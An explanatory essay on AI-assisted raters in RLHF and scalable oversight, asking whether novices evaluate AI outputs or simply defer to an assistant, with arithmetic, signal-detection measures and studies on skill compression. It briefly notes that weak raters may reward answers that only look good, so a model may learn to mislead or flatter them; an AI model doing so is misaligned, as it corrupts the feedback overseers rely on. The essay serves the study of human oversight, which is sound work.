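# When AI-assisted novices rate AI outputs: evaluation or deference

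## What is an AI-assisted rater, and what would it mean to defer?

An AI-assisted rater is a person who judges the output of an AI system with help from an AI system. Developers pay raters to say which of two answers is better, whether a statement is true, or whether code does what the user asked. They use these verdicts to train and evaluate their models. Some developers now give raters an AI assistant because many outputs have become too hard for an ordinary rater to judge alone. A rater with an assistant can reach a correct verdict by judging the output or by repeating the assistant's conclusion.

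Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case from Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They hired crowdworkers through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and showed them sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini (then called Bard) had given to its users. The workers had to say whether each sentence was factually accurate. They came from a pool filtered for general competence and had no particular skill in checking facts. A blue box above the sentence carried the heading "Experimental AI-generated Fact-check" and a warning that the contents could be misleading.

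One sample display concerns a chatbot's sentence about vitamin C in strawberries. The assistant has split the sentence into two claims: that strawberries are a source of vitamin C, and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily need. Each claim has a short summary of the evidence and a predicted verdict. The display then shows an overall verdict of "Accurate", a confidence of 95%, and three quotations from web pages. A review of research on berries gives a range of 5 to 50 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of fresh strawberries, a page on vitamins puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg, and a US Department of Agriculture table gives 58.8 mg per 100 g. The worker can read the quotations, open the search results behind them, search the web independently, or click "Accurate" and move on to the next sentence.

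The 95% is the share of the assistant's runs on a sentence that agreed with the majority verdict. Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors before calculating this share. They told the workers that they could read it as the likelihood that the verdict was correct.

### What the ratings are for

The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions. They then collect human raters' preferences between answers to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates new answers that the raters have never seen, the reward model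 scores them in the raters' place, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The mathematics of the reward model is short. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to one prompt. The standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

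Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points for A gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability of the answer the rater chose. When A leads by two points, the penalty is about 0.13 if the rater chose A, and the scores change little. If the rater chose B, the penalty is about 2.13, and training raises B's score relative to A's. The formula includes only the rater's choice, so a choice copied from an assistant has the same effect on the reward model as one that took ten minutes of checking.

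The strawberry worker judges a single sentence instead of comparing two. Lambert describes a related type of reward model, the outcome reward model, which learns from individual answers labeled correct or incorrect. This model, too, receives only the label from the rater.

Developers also use ratings to test models. To find out how often a chatbot makes false statements, a developer can have people rate a sample of its sentences and count the errors. Lambert notes that language models now do much of this scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and their correct answers.

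Developers now train models on human feedback, on feedback from other models, and on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. In Lambert's account, model-generated data dominates where models are more reliable than people, while human judgment remains essential at the frontier of what models can do and for establishing the truth that everything else is measured against. The items left to human raters will therefore tend to be the ones that people find hard. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several lost the work because they had used AI to do it. A rater may therefore have an assistant that the developer neither chose nor knows about.

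Official assistants exist to help raters catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot. OpenAI therefore built CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of ChatGPT's code for raters to read. In one example, ChatGPT has to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". Its code tests whether the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT's comment notes that a directory with a similar name could pass this test, as "/safedir2" would. Raters without much programming experience might never think of this, but after reading the comment, they can try such a path and see what happens.

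Without this kind of help, raters may be unable to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Jain and colleagues explain that such raters will reward answers for looking good, and the model may learn to mislead or flatter.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Giving raters an assistant is one of several methods of scalable oversight, which are meant to let weaker evaluators supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. (Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest overseeing many outputs.) *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists some of the others. In debate, a model argues both for and against an answer and a human judge decides. In another family of methods, people train a critic model to raise points that matter for the rating, and use it while supervising the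 main model. The simplest method on the list is to let people question the model in an ordinary chat.

Such a method can't be tested on outputs that nobody is able to judge, because nobody could say whether the assisted rater was right. Bowman and colleagues take up an earlier proposal called sandwiching, which avoids this problem by choosing a task on which some people know the answer. The model must be better at the task than a group of novices and worse than a group of experts. The novices try to get reliable performance out of the model using any technique they like, but without help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. When the novices are satisfied, the experts judge the result.

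In their example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical text. The model was trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on a great deal of outdated research and uninformed talk from social media. The novices might, for instance, ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with consistent reasons. Clinicians would then assess the advice. Humanity would be in the same position as the novices with a model more capable than any expert, but without experts who could catch the mistakes.

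The design measures success by the gap between novice and expert performance. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps this measure and applies the design to software development, with users who can neither fully specify what they want nor reliably verify what the model delivers. DeepMind's fact-checking project has the same structure. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on that project, Bridgers (2024) describes crowdworkers who are weaker fact-checkers than the assistant, which in turn is weaker than the specialists. Three of these trained specialists rate each sentence, and their majority rating serves as the correct label.

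In practice, experimenters simplify the design. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers, and let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. These simplifications are sensible, but they make it easy to forget that the novices were originally supposed to build what Bowman and colleagues call "justified confidence" that they were performing the task reliably, as well as to perform it reliably. An answer key measures how often the novices are right, but not whether they had good grounds for thinking they were.

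### Where the assistant comes from

What a rater's agreement is worth depends on how the assistant is related to the overseen model, the system whose outputs are under review.

Sometimes the assistant is also the model being rated. Bowman and colleagues had participants question the same model whose unreliable answers they were trying to improve on. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human oversight, uses the term "interactive open consultancy" for consulting the model under evaluation, in which the model argues for its own answer and the rater decides whether to accept it. If the rater simply defers, the developer gets the model's own answer back as a grade on that answer, and learns nothing that was not already in the output.

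The assistant can also be a copy of the overseen model with some further training. CriticGPT comes close to this, since OpenAI built it on GPT-4, and GPT-4 models also powered ChatGPT. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT to find bugs that its trainers had inserted into ChatGPT's code, so CriticGPT may well catch errors that ChatGPT makes. But if GPT-4 never learned some fact about file systems, both models are likely to lack it, and a rater who defers to CriticGPT will miss the resulting error.

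If the assistant is an independent model, made by different people from different data, it is less likely to share the errors of the model being rated. A rater who defers to it then gives the developer some information, namely the assistant's opinion, but the developer could have collected that opinion directly without paying the rater.

Real assistants do not always fit one of these categories. Jain and colleagues made their fact-checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people, and the sentences it checks came from earlier Gemini models, so it is a separate system from the same family. It also searches the web and quotes, word for word, pages that neither it nor the earlier models wrote. A rater who reads those quotations, rather than only the verdict, has evidence from outside the family.

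### Evaluation and deference

Suppose two workers, Anna and Ben, rate the strawberry sentence, and the specialists have labelled it accurate. Anna sees the word "Accurate" and the 95% and clicks "Accurate". Ben reads the quotations, compares 58.8 mg with a daily need of 40 mg, and concludes that 100 g of strawberries is more than enough for a day. Then he notices that the berry review gives a range starting at 5 mg, only an eighth of the daily need, so he looks up another source before deciding that the typical figure is high enough. He clicks "Accurate" too. Both get full marks, and any model trained on their labels receives the same label twice.

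Now suppose the chatbot says that blueberries contain more vitamin C than strawberries, and the assistant wrongly calls this accurate while showing the same quotations. According to the berry review in the box, strawberries contain about four times as much vitamin C as blueberries. Ben would find the contradiction, but Anna would click "Accurate" again.

Ben evaluates, meaning that he reaches a verdict by a check whose result depends on whether the output is right. Anna defers, meaning that she adopts the assistant's verdict without a check that could have led to a different one. A worker who spends three minutes on the assistant's summary and finds it convincing has still deferred if an equally fluent summary of a false claim would have been just as convincing. Effort is therefore a poor guide to whether a rater has deferred, and so is the amount of help they take, since Ben got nearly all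 his evidence from the assistant and still evaluated the output.

Most rating probably falls somewhere between Anna and Ben. A worker may check one of the two claims and take the other on trust, or may rely on the quotations but not on the summary. Another may accept every verdict with a high confidence figure and investigate the rest. That is often reasonable, but accepting a verdict because of its confidence figure is still deference. People defer to doctors, and a novice who knows that the assistant is right more often than they are might score best by copying it every time. The developer then gets only the assistant's opinion, recorded as a human rating. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) explains that combining human and AI judgments can do better than either alone, because people and AI systems make different kinds of errors, but that showing people the AI's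 output can discourage independent judgment. When raters defer, they repeat the assistant's errors, so combining their judgments with the assistant's brings no improvement.

Disagreeing with the assistant doesn't prove that a rater has evaluated the output either. A worker who distrusts AI and always marks the opposite of what the box shows has checked as little as Anna. Bridgers asks for raters who neither hand their decisions over to the assistant nor become so sceptical that they ignore it.

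All this makes the usual measure of success hard to interpret. In a sandwiching experiment, the assistant knows more than the novices, so novices will move closer to the experts whether they copy it or use it to judge better. Experimenters often find that AI help narrows the measured performance gap between novices and experts, an effect known as skill compression. A group of Bens and a group of Annas would both narrow the gap, and the experimenter can't tell them apart from the score alone.

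## How can copying look like better judgment, and what tells them apart?

A little arithmetic shows how far copying alone can narrow the gap between novices and experts. Suppose the assistant is right on a share a of the items, and a rater working alone is right on a share p. When the assistant is available, the rater copies its verdict on a share d of the items, with no sense of which verdicts are right, and judges the rest exactly as before. The rater's accuracy with help is then

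da + (1 − d)p.

The first term is the same for all raters who copy at the same rate, so it cancels when an experimenter subtracts the novices' score from the experts'. This leaves the original gap multiplied by 1 − d. If raters copy three verdicts in four, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size, even though nobody's judgment has improved.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant is right 85% of the time, and raters copy it on 75% of the items. Working alone, novices are right 60% of the time and experts 80%.

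| Items | Novice alone | Novice with help | Expert alone | Expert with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Assistant right | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Assistant wrong | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

An experimenter who computed only the top row would report that help had cut the gap from 20 points to 5. Accuracy is far lower in the bottom row, where the assistant is wrong. Every copied verdict there is also wrong, so novices can be right only on the quarter of items they judge themselves, and they get 60% of those right. In a batch of 1,000 items, the assistant makes 150 errors. Novices working alone would judge 90 of those items correctly, but with help they judge only about 22 correctly.

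The model assumes that novices and experts copy equally often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It reanalyzed ten sets of decisions that people had made with and without AI advice, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. In the five sets where the same people had judged the same cases both ways, it found no systematic difference in how readily strong and weak performers accepted advice. But skill compression doesn't depend on equal copying. Copying raises the experts' score in the example too, so if they ignored the assistant completely, they would stay at 0.80 and the gap would shrink even further, to about one point.

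The bottom two rows are also based on the assumption that a rater's own errors are independent of the assistant's. This is often false, since an item that is hard for one may be hard for both. Jain and colleagues measured this overlap on sentences where their fact-checking assistant had low confidence. Raters without help were right on 71.3% of the sentences the assistant judged correctly, but on only 61.5% of those it got wrong. The second figure is therefore the baseline for measuring how much harm wrong advice does.

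### A test for a gain in judgment

For items with a yes/no answer, two rates describe what a rater does with advice. Let r be the share of right verdicts that the rater accepts, and w the share of wrong verdicts that the rater accepts. A rater who never looks at the assistant will still agree with it much of the time. If this rater is right with probability p on every item, they agree with right verdicts at rate p and with wrong ones at rate 1 − p, so that

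r − w = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

For the novice at 0.60, the difference is 0.20. Blind copying raises both rates, but it raises w more, so the difference falls to (1 − d)(2p − 1). The novice in the table accepts 90% of right verdicts and 85% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.05. Better judgment would instead raise the difference above 0.20. When the rater's errors overlap with the assistant's, the benchmark is the rater's unaided accuracy on items with right advice, plus their unaided accuracy on items with wrong advice, minus 1. For the raters in Jain and colleagues' study, this benchmark is about 0.33.

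A rater can pass this test and still do worse than the assistant. Overall accuracy is ar + (1 − a)(1 − w). Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, and a rater accepts 95% of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. The rater's r − w is 0.35, well above the novice's 0.20. But in 1,000 items, the rater catches 40 of the 100 errors and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 right verdicts, for an accuracy of 0.895. Accepting every verdict would have given 0.90. With an assistant that is right 85% of the time, the same two rates give 0.8675, which is better than the assistant's 0.85. A more accurate assistant leaves fewer errors to catch, so a rater can make fewer false rejections before doing worse than the assistant.

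Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that if raters can't tell right advice from wrong and the assistant is right more than half the time, their expected score rises linearly with the share of advice they accept and never exceeds the assistant's own. With an assistant that is 70% accurate, they score 58% if they accept 70% of its verdicts and 70% if they accept all of them. So any change to the display that makes these raters accept more advice, such as a more confident tone, will raise their measured accuracy.

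Equal scores can even come from opposite behavior. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept half of this assistant's verdicts at random and score 50%. One kind of explanation leads them to accept only 30% of the verdicts, all of them correct. Another leads them to accept 90%, and the 10% they reject are also correct. They score 60% with either explanation, but they catch all of the assistant's errors with the first and none with the second.

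### Splitting results by whether the assistant was right

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy separately for items with right and wrong advice, alongside raters' unaided accuracy on the same items. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants received advice from an AI system that drew on several kinds of data. Adding explanations raised their rate of appropriate reliance, which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The explanations made people follow the advice more, with no measurable difference in the effect between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against treating the higher overall rate as evidence that participants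 became better at telling right advice from wrong.

Splitting accuracy by whether the advice was right or wrong can badly mislead without a comparison to unaided accuracy, which is easy to leave out. A novice who gets 40% of items right when the advice is wrong seems to have followed the assistant into error, but might have scored 40% on those items without it. The baseline also has to be current. Jain and colleagues ran a new unaided group alongside each later wave of experiments, because raters drawn from the same pool might improve with practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set did rise, from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last, so using the old baseline would have attributed the gains from practice to the assistant.

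Another weakness, which Jain and colleagues point out, is that they sorted the items by the assistant's final verdict. A wrong verdict can come with sound evidence, as in the blueberry case, and a rater who does well on such items may owe it to the assistant. A right verdict can also come with a faulty explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes an extension by Morrison and colleagues that therefore scores explanations separately from verdicts.

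A rater who judges 100 items with a 90% accurate assistant will see about ten errors. If they catch four, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Experimenters can pool many raters to get a more precise average, but a developer who wants to know whether one particular rater is checking needs many more judgments from that rater.

### The assistant's own score as a baseline

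Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies reported the accuracy of the final decisions, but that figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy raters would have had by always accepting the assistant's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues showed that raters who can't tell right advice from wrong never do better than the assistant on average, so if raters with AI help reliably beat the assistant, they can't simply have been copying it.

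A test of whether AI help improved raters' judgment should compare their assisted accuracy with both the AI's accuracy and their own unaided accuracy. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, saw an AI prediction after each judgment, and could then change their answer. The AI classifier was 86% accurate on ordinary reviews, but the experimenters selected reviews so that half the predictions were wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction finished with 53.9% accuracy, which was above the 50% they would have got by accepting every prediction but below the 55.5% accuracy of their unaided first answers.

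A score below the assistant's is even harder to interpret. The rater above who scored 0.895 caught four errors in ten. In some experiments, hardly anyone could have done better than the assistant. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed a study by Lai and Tan that also used hotel reviews. In that study, people working alone were right about 51% of the time and the AI system 87%. Guo and colleagues calculated that even a perfect reasoner, choosing between the person's answer and the AI's on each review, would have done only slightly better than by always taking the AI's. They concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together.

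### Planted errors

Since a good assistant makes few errors, experimenters often add some. They change a correct verdict to a wrong one, show it among ordinary verdicts, and count how often raters object. Because they know where the errors are, they can measure w without waiting for the assistant to fail.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether people would notice errors planted in an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities, from factual accuracy to pacing, using a five-point scale. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score, and could revise their own ratings. The instructions told them to verify the scores and not copy them, but did not mention that the researchers had moved some by two points or more. They gave low agreement to 44% of the planted errors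 and to 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

The 10% rate of objecting to correct answers matters as much as the 44% rate of catching errors. A rater who objected to everything would catch every planted error, so an experiment that counts only catches can't show whether raters recognize errors or just object often. On yes/no items, a rater with these two rates would be more accurate than the assistant only if the assistant were right less than about 81% of the time.

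Dong and colleagues also found that experts seldom acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. The low revision rate is less worrying than it sounds, because the experts had rated every video before seeing any AI score, and an expert who spots a bad score can leave a good rating alone. A study therefore has to measure whether experts notice errors separately from whether they revise their ratings. Agreement among the experts rose after they saw the AI scores, but it would also rise if they had copied the same scores.

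Planted errors need screening, because a careful rater loses marks for accepting one that is actually true. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores and discarded eight, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of scientific papers, reports a hand check of 40 planted errors, of which 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors.

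People who catch planted errors may not catch real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. An experimenter who flips an assistant's verdict also usually leaves sound evidence beneath it, whereas an assistant that makes a real mistake may have based its summary on misleading evidence. A high catch rate on flipped verdicts may therefore overstate how well raters catch real mistakes.

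Planting too many errors can also make people check more carefully. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewing figures that another AI had taken from company accounts looked up more of them when the experimenter told it that the error rate was higher. The paper draws no conclusions about people, but a human rater who keeps finding errors has the same reason to look harder. As a precaution, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) spread 12 planted errors over three copies of each paper so that no copy contained an unusual number.

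### Signal detection

Rates of acceptance mix two things, namely how well a rater can tell right advice from wrong and how willing the rater is to accept advice of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates them. Its usual form assumes that each piece of advice gives the rater an impression of quality, that right advice makes a better impression on average, and that the rater accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the acceptance rates determine both the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold:

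d′ = Z(r) − Z(w)

c = −½ [Z(r) + Z(w)]

Z converts a rate into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is zero for a rater who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. The bias c is negative for a rater who leans towards accepting and positive for one who leans towards rejecting. Without help, the novice at 0.60 has a d′ of 0.51 and no bias. When the novice copies three verdicts in four, d′ drops to about 0.25 and c to about −1.16.

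Berger and colleagues use this approach to explain why people gain less from advice than they could. In their ten datasets, when the AI system contradicted a person's first answer, the person adopted right advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. They then looked at how a second person, who had never seen the AI's verdict, had answered the items where the first person and the AI disagreed. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and disagreed in 47% of those where it was wrong. Applying the formulas to these averages gives nearly the same d′ for both groups, about 0.43 for the people who received advice and 0.48 for the second group. The groups differ mainly in bias, roughly +0.63 against −0.31, which makes the second group look twice as perceptive if only right advice is counted. The comparison is rough, because the people who received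 advice had already committed themselves to the opposite answer.

Under these formulas, a low r − w can also come from leniency alone. A novice whose sensitivity stays at 0.51, but who becomes lenient enough to accept 90% of right advice, will accept about 78% of wrong advice, so r − w falls from 0.20 to 0.12. A value above 2p − 1 is stronger evidence, because r − w is greatest for a given sensitivity when the rater has no bias, and only higher sensitivity can raise it further.

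Studies do not always define "signal" the same way. Berger and colleagues use it to mean correct advice, while in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) it means a theme that 290 people tried to detect in sets of 16 words. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Their overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly from those of people without AI, but they had a lower threshold, meaning they needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task tended to have higher sensitivity, but not a different threshold. Reporting only accuracy would have missed the effect of the AI. A lower threshold for seeing themes is not the same as copying, so the study's bias figures don't measure how often participants deferred to the AI.

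We can't tell from a low d′ alone why a rater's sensitivity is low. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats human oversight as a signal detection task, lists the ability to notice the relevant cues as a separate precondition, and includes poor interfaces and short viewing times among the obstacles. A rater who looks carefully at a display that hides the decisive fact will have the same low sensitivity as one who doesn't look.

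### Two rates for changes of mind

Schemmer and colleagues object to plain acceptance rates because a rater who accepts right advice may only have had the same answer already. They therefore record an answer before the advice and another after it, and count only the items where the first answer and the advice differ. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers items where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of those items on which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers items where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, and is the share on which the person stayed with the right answer. Both would be 100% for an ideal rater. (When the answer is a quantity, researchers can use the weight on advice instead.)

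Either rate can mislead on its own. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples went with a higher RAIR than explanations that only marked the important features. That result alone would have looked like an improvement, but the explanations with examples also went with a lower RSR than no explanation.

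Under the deference model, someone who switches blindly on a share d of disagreements has a RAIR of d and an RSR of 1 − d, so the two rates add up to 100%. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the group that saw only the AI's prediction had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. That means they switched on 29.6% of the occasions when they should have and on 28.1% of the occasions when they shouldn't have, which is almost exactly what blind switching would produce. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but the group was reluctant to switch at all, and that alone gives a high RSR. A second group also saw which words had influenced the prediction. Its RAIR of 38.9% and RSR of 69.5% add up to 108%, which suggests some real ability to tell good advice from bad, although the rise in RAIR was only just significant.

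These measures leave out items on which the rater's first answer and the advice agree, including those where both are wrong. These may be the most dangerous items for oversight, because nothing prompts the rater to look again. Raees and Papangelis show that this choice matters. A person who starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and stays wrong counts as over-reliant under the traditional definition but isn't counted under that of Schemmer and colleagues. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used the traditional approach, ten used that of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used another. They saw no consensus on which measures to report.

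Asking people for a first answer can also change the deference it is meant to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may become anchored to their first guess, and that in many real settings nobody decides independently before seeing the AI's decision. The strawberry raters saw the assistant's verdict together with the sentence. An experiment that made them answer first might find less deference than occurs in ordinary work.

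### How often people follow advice, and how well they choose when to

A rater can lose accuracy by following the assistant too often or too seldom, or by following it a sensible number of times but on the wrong items. Guo and colleagues put a separate price on each mistake. They consider only the items on which the rater's own answer and the assistant's differ, and call the share on which the rater goes with the assistant the reliance level. Then they compare four scores:

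- the baseline, which is the better of always following the assistant and always following the rater's own answer;
- the benchmark, which a perfectly rational person would get by choosing between the two answers item by item, using all the information on display;
- the best score a rational person could get if forced to follow the assistant exactly as often as the real rater did;
- the real rater's score.

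The reliance loss is the difference between the second and third scores, and the discrimination loss is the difference between the third and fourth. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that combining the two answers could add to the score.

Suppose a rater and an assistant disagree on 40 of 100 items, with the assistant right on 28 of these and the rater on 12. They agree on the other 60 and are right on 54 of them. Always following the assistant would give 82 correct answers. If the information on display is enough to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 94. The rater actually follows the assistant on 32 of the 40 disagreements, and the assistant is right on only 24 of those, so the rater also scores 82. A rational person who had to follow the assistant 32 times would accept all 28 of its correct verdicts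 and four wrong ones, scoring 90. The rater therefore loses four points by following the assistant too often, which advice to trust it less would address, and eight by following it on the wrong items.

This distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations had not improved people's results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

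The method depends on estimating what a perfect reasoner would have done, which is difficult when every item is a different text. If the calculation assumes that each item's outcome can be known from its text, the benchmark is too high, and raters are blamed for missing what nobody could have seen. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate for their main results, then reached the same conclusions with a stricter one that groups similar items together. The benchmark also includes only the choice between the rater's answer and the assistant's, so raters get no credit for discovering that both are wrong.

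### Records of what raters checked

All of these measures use raters' answers to infer whether they checked. A rating website can also record which quotations a rater opened, which searches they ran and how long they took. These records can settle questions that scores leave open. When Jain and colleagues showed raters only search results, those raters were about as accurate as raters without help, whether the assistant was right or wrong. They suggest that people may have ignored the results, and a log of clicks would show whether they did.

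*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports an experiment that tracked whether participants based their decisions on the AI's explanation or on the evidence behind it. Participants who reported more reliance on the system in a questionnaire followed its advice more often and used its explanations somewhat more. Using the evidence was associated with lower reliance. Reading an explanation may therefore be part of deferring to the AI. The link with evidence is only a correlation, though, and people who are already suspicious of the AI may be more likely to check the evidence.

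Time spent on a decision is a cruder record of checking than a log of look-ups. Benk and Miller's participants took 28.9 seconds per decision when they were given only a recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they had to explore the evidence without one, but the slower group was not significantly more accurate. A log of look-ups can also overstate what a checker learned. In *Counting the Bandages*, an invisible formatting character in three company names made every look-up for those companies fail, so the reviewer tried to check them but saw nothing.

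A log can't show whether checking the evidence could have changed a rater's answer. Anna could open all three quotations about strawberries, leave them on the screen for a minute and click "Accurate" as she had always meant to. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep the assistant's verdict the same and give a randomly chosen half of the raters a quotation that contradicts it. If both halves accept the verdict equally often, the contradicting quotation made no difference to the raters' answers, however many of them opened it.

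## Does AI help narrow the gap between novices and experts, and does the gain last?

Most of the evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts comes from studies of people doing ordinary work, such as answering customers or writing reports, rather than rating AI outputs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American company that sells business software. The company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested replies during the chat and linked to technical documents. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

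The company trained only a few agents at a time, so people on the same team got the assistant in different months. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the progress of agents who had the assistant with that of agents who did not yet have it. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from an average of 2 to about 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents, judged by their earlier speed, resolution rate and customer ratings, resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in problems resolved per hour, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

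The agents' wording also converged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored the similarity of chats on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in meaning). Chats by high- and low-skilled agents scored 0.55 against each other without the assistant and 0.61 with it. The increase is larger than it looks because even a skilled agent's own messages from before and after the assistant arrived scored only 0.67. The less skilled agents changed their wording most.

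Novices may have sounded more like experts because they were learning how experts handle a customer, but pasting the assistant's suggestions would have the same effect even without learning. The developers had trained the assistant on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents, and agents adopted 38% of its suggestions, either by pasting them or by typing something very similar. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, partly because the topics customers asked about may also have changed.

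Shorter customer service chats and higher ratings don't always mean better answers. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, an AI assistant improved both measures but did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days. It also disrupted the work of the best agents.

### Writing, consulting and education

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two experiments from 2023 that had already found the same pattern among office workers. Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals. Access to ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time they took by about 0.83 standard deviations, and the weaker writers gained more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting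 Group. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Those who started in the lower half improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for those in the upper half.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also included a task beyond the AI's abilities, on which consultants who used AI did worse than those who worked without it. They called the boundary between tasks within the AI's abilities and tasks beyond them the "jagged technological frontier", and it is hard to see in advance. If the experiment had included only tasks that suited the AI, it would have shown only gains.

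Companies tend to hire people of similar ability for the same job, which limits the gap that studies of their workers can find. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina and divided them by education. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, worked through several documents, and replied with a diagnosis and a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With an assistant built on GPT-4.1, both groups improved and the difference fell to 0.139, about a quarter as large, though copying the assistant's answers could by itself produce a drop of this size.

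AI doesn't always help weaker performers most. Cruces and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The adviser had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but businesses that had been doing well did better and those that had been doing badly did worse. This may be because entrepreneurs have to pick out the good advice before it can help, whereas support agents can often send a suggested reply as it is.

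### Where a gap remains

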